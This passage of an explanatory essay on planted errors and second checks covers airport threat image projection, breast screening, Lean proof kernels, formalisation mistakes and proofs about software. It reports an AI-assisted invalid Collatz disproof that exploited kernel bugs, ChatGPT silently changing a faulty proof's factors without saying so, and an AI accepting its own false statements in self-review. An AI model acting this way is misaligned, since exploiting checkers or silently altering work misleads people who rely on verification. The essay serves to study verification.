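Errors are rare in much real checking, as cancers are in breast screening, and they may be even rarer for a second checker. If 1% of documents contain an error and the first checker finds and corrects 80% of them, 0.2% of the documents that reach the second checker contain one.

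This also means that tests with many planted errors, such as the nurse trial, tend to make checkers look better than they are.

### Planted threats in airport baggage

To show screeners threats more often, airports use software called threat image projection, which adds stored X-ray images of guns, knives or bombs to the X-rays of passengers' bags. Screeners then find out whether they caught each fake threat, while they would almost never learn whether they had missed a real one. The airport also gets a hit rate for each screener. At many airports under European Union rules, a screener who falls below a minimum hit rate has to retrain and pass a test before returning to work.

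Screeners usually catch most of the projected threats. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) cite earlier detection rates of about 80% and 90%, and report 88% at the European airport they studied. They then asked 51 professional screeners to rate how realistic 600 of the images looked.

After adjustment for how the researchers chose the images, 34% had a visible flaw or showed an unlikely scene. In some, the threat seemed to pass through another object, such as the heel of a shoe. In others, it lay where no attacker would hide it; one example was a gun on top of a small purse. The problem affected 65% of images when the software added the threat to loose items in a tray, but 8% when it added the threat to a bag.

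Unrealistic images could inflate the hit rate. If screeners caught 88% of the images overall, including all of the unrealistic 34%, they caught only about 82% of the realistic ones. Worse, screeners might learn to look for signs of the software instead of signs of a weapon. Riz à Porta and colleagues did not test whether this happened, or whether the projected threats helped screeners catch real ones. They argue that the system still serves its purpose because two-thirds of the images looked realistic.

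The evidence from medical images is less encouraging. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that catch trials, which are extra images with known targets, did not improve sensitivity over having two people screen. Because this compares two remedies, it does not show that catch trials are useless. They also take time, since in a programme with 3.5 cancers per 1,000 women, raising the share of images with cancer to 10% would mean adding about 1,070 planted cancer cases to every 10,000 real cases.

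Planted errors are useful for measurement even if they don't make anyone more attentive. If both checkers receive the same planted errors during their normal work, the organisation can keep counting the errors that both miss long after the first audit. The main requirement is that the planted errors be hard enough, which was also the FBI consultant's worry about decoy fingerprints.

### A checker that tests every step

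Mathematical proofs can have a second check that does not depend on anyone's attention. Lean is a programming language in which people and AI systems can write proofs. Its kernel, a small program at its core, accepts a proof only if every step follows from the definitions, the axioms and the theorems already proved.

In November 2026, OpenAI released an AI-written disproof of the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, together with a Lean proof. The conjecture concerns polytopes, which are shapes with flat sides in any number of dimensions. A polytope's diameter is the most edges you ever need to travel along to get from one corner to another. For a cube it is 3. Kalai (2026) explains in *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News* that the conjecture said the diameter is always at most some fixed polynomial in the number of sides and dimensions. The disproof shows that no such polynomial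 exists.

In *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*, the optimization researcher Sophie Huiberts accepted the result without looking at the proof, because it came with a Lean certificate. Nobody could have checked the result by building an example, because the smallest polytope in the construction has 10 to the power of 10¹⁹ dimensions, according to what an AI told Huiberts.

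This trust is reasonable because the kernel and a mathematician are unlikely to make the same mistake. A step that looks right but isn't can fool both the writer of a proof and an expert referee. The kernel applies fixed rules regardless of how convincing a step looks, so it can accept a wrong step only if its code has a bug.

Because bugs exist and someone can look for them, Lean's reference manual treats unreviewed AI-generated proofs as potentially malicious and recommends a tool called comparator. Comparator confirms that a proof proves the exact statement people wrote beforehand and uses no unapproved axioms. It can also run the proof through several kernels written by different people.

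In July 2026, two of these kernels accepted an invalid, AI-assisted disproof of the Collatz conjecture, a famous problem about whole numbers. The forum user skybrian quotes an account of the incident in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*. The disproof exploited a bug in the official kernel and an unrelated bug in a slightly outdated version of nanoda, a kernel that another programmer had written separately. A third kernel, lean4lean, had the same bug as the official kernel because its developers had copied the design of that part.

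Two unrelated bugs would hardly ever let the same faulty proof through by accident. But multiplying the kernels' failure rates does not give a reliable estimate of the risk when a person or an AI can search for a proof that gets past both. An ordinary proof would not have triggered the official kernel's bug, which required code that bypassed Lean's usual checks, and the developers had a fix ready an hour after the report. The August release notes for Lean (2026) describe another invalid proof that both the official kernel and nanoda accepted, and that lean4lean would probably have rejected. Running several up-to-date kernels is therefore still worthwhile, particularly if they do not share code.

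### What Lean leaves for people to check

Lean can show that a statement follows from the axioms, but not that the statement is the intended one. For example, Lean's natural numbers have no negatives, so 3 − 5 equals 0. Someone who wants to prove that one quantity is never smaller than another might write that the first minus the second is at least zero. With natural numbers, Lean will accept a proof of that even if the first quantity is smaller. *Formal Conjectures* (2026), a collection of formally stated mathematical problems, lists this kind of subtraction, missing brackets and forgotten assumptions as common sources of mistakes.

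Such mistakes are common even in careful work. For *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026), Browning, Ledvinka and colleagues spent ten months writing formal versions of the main results of 50 papers. The team, which included mathematicians from several fields, reviewed each statement in depth. Two AI models then audited the statements, and one of the models did so twice. The audits found mistakes in 11 of the 50. In another seven cases, the published paper itself omitted an assumption, usually a trivial one, without which the theorem was false. By October 2026, the *Formal Conjectures* collection had 3,604 statements and had accepted 511 corrections of this kind.

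The audits by Browning and colleagues met several of the conditions for a good second check. The AI models had the original papers, had not written the statements and could test special cases, and people reviewed the models' findings. Nobody planted errors, so the number of errors that both the people and the models missed is unknown, although nobody has found any more since the release.

AI models have done worse at checking their own statements. *AI4SLT* (2026) describes a project in which three false statements survived several rounds of an AI's self-review. When the AI could not prove them, it kept proposing bigger changes to the proof. A person eventually found counterexamples. These are only three cases, but they fit the finding that models tend to accept their own mistakes. *AI4SLT* recommends that a person review every statement before anyone tries to prove it, and that the statement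 be re-examined if attempts to prove it keep failing.

Lean's acceptance of a statement as well formed is very weak evidence that the statement has the intended meaning. In *Magenta* (2026), an AI judge rejected 67% of the machine-written statements of competition problems that Lean had accepted as well formed. The judge could be wrong too, so 67% is not an exact error rate. Two people could also write the formal statement separately and use Lean to prove that the versions are equivalent, which would expose any misreading they did not share.

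A correct Lean proof does not guarantee that the written proof published beside it is correct. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, gave ChatGPT a true statement about x³ − x² − x + 1 with a faulty proof, which factored the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², and asked for the same argument in Lean. ChatGPT corrected the factors to (x − 1)²(x + 1) without saying so and produced a valid proof, so anyone who saw only that Lean had accepted it might have believed the original argument. They also found differences between the written and Lean versions of OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow. One estimate uses four extra derivatives in the written proof and five in the closest Lean version. They do not say that the written proof is wrong. The theorem rests on the Lean proof, but a mathematician who wants to reuse a step from the written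 proof still has to check that step.

Proofs about software leave a similar gap. Ten AI agents wrote a file-compression program and proved properties of it in Lean (*who watches the watchers*, kirancodes.me). *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (jmason.ie, 2026) quotes the results of 105 million test runs, which found no memory errors in the program's own code but did find two bugs in parts the proofs did not cover. Before anyone relies on such a program, somebody has to compare what the agents proved with what its users need it to do.
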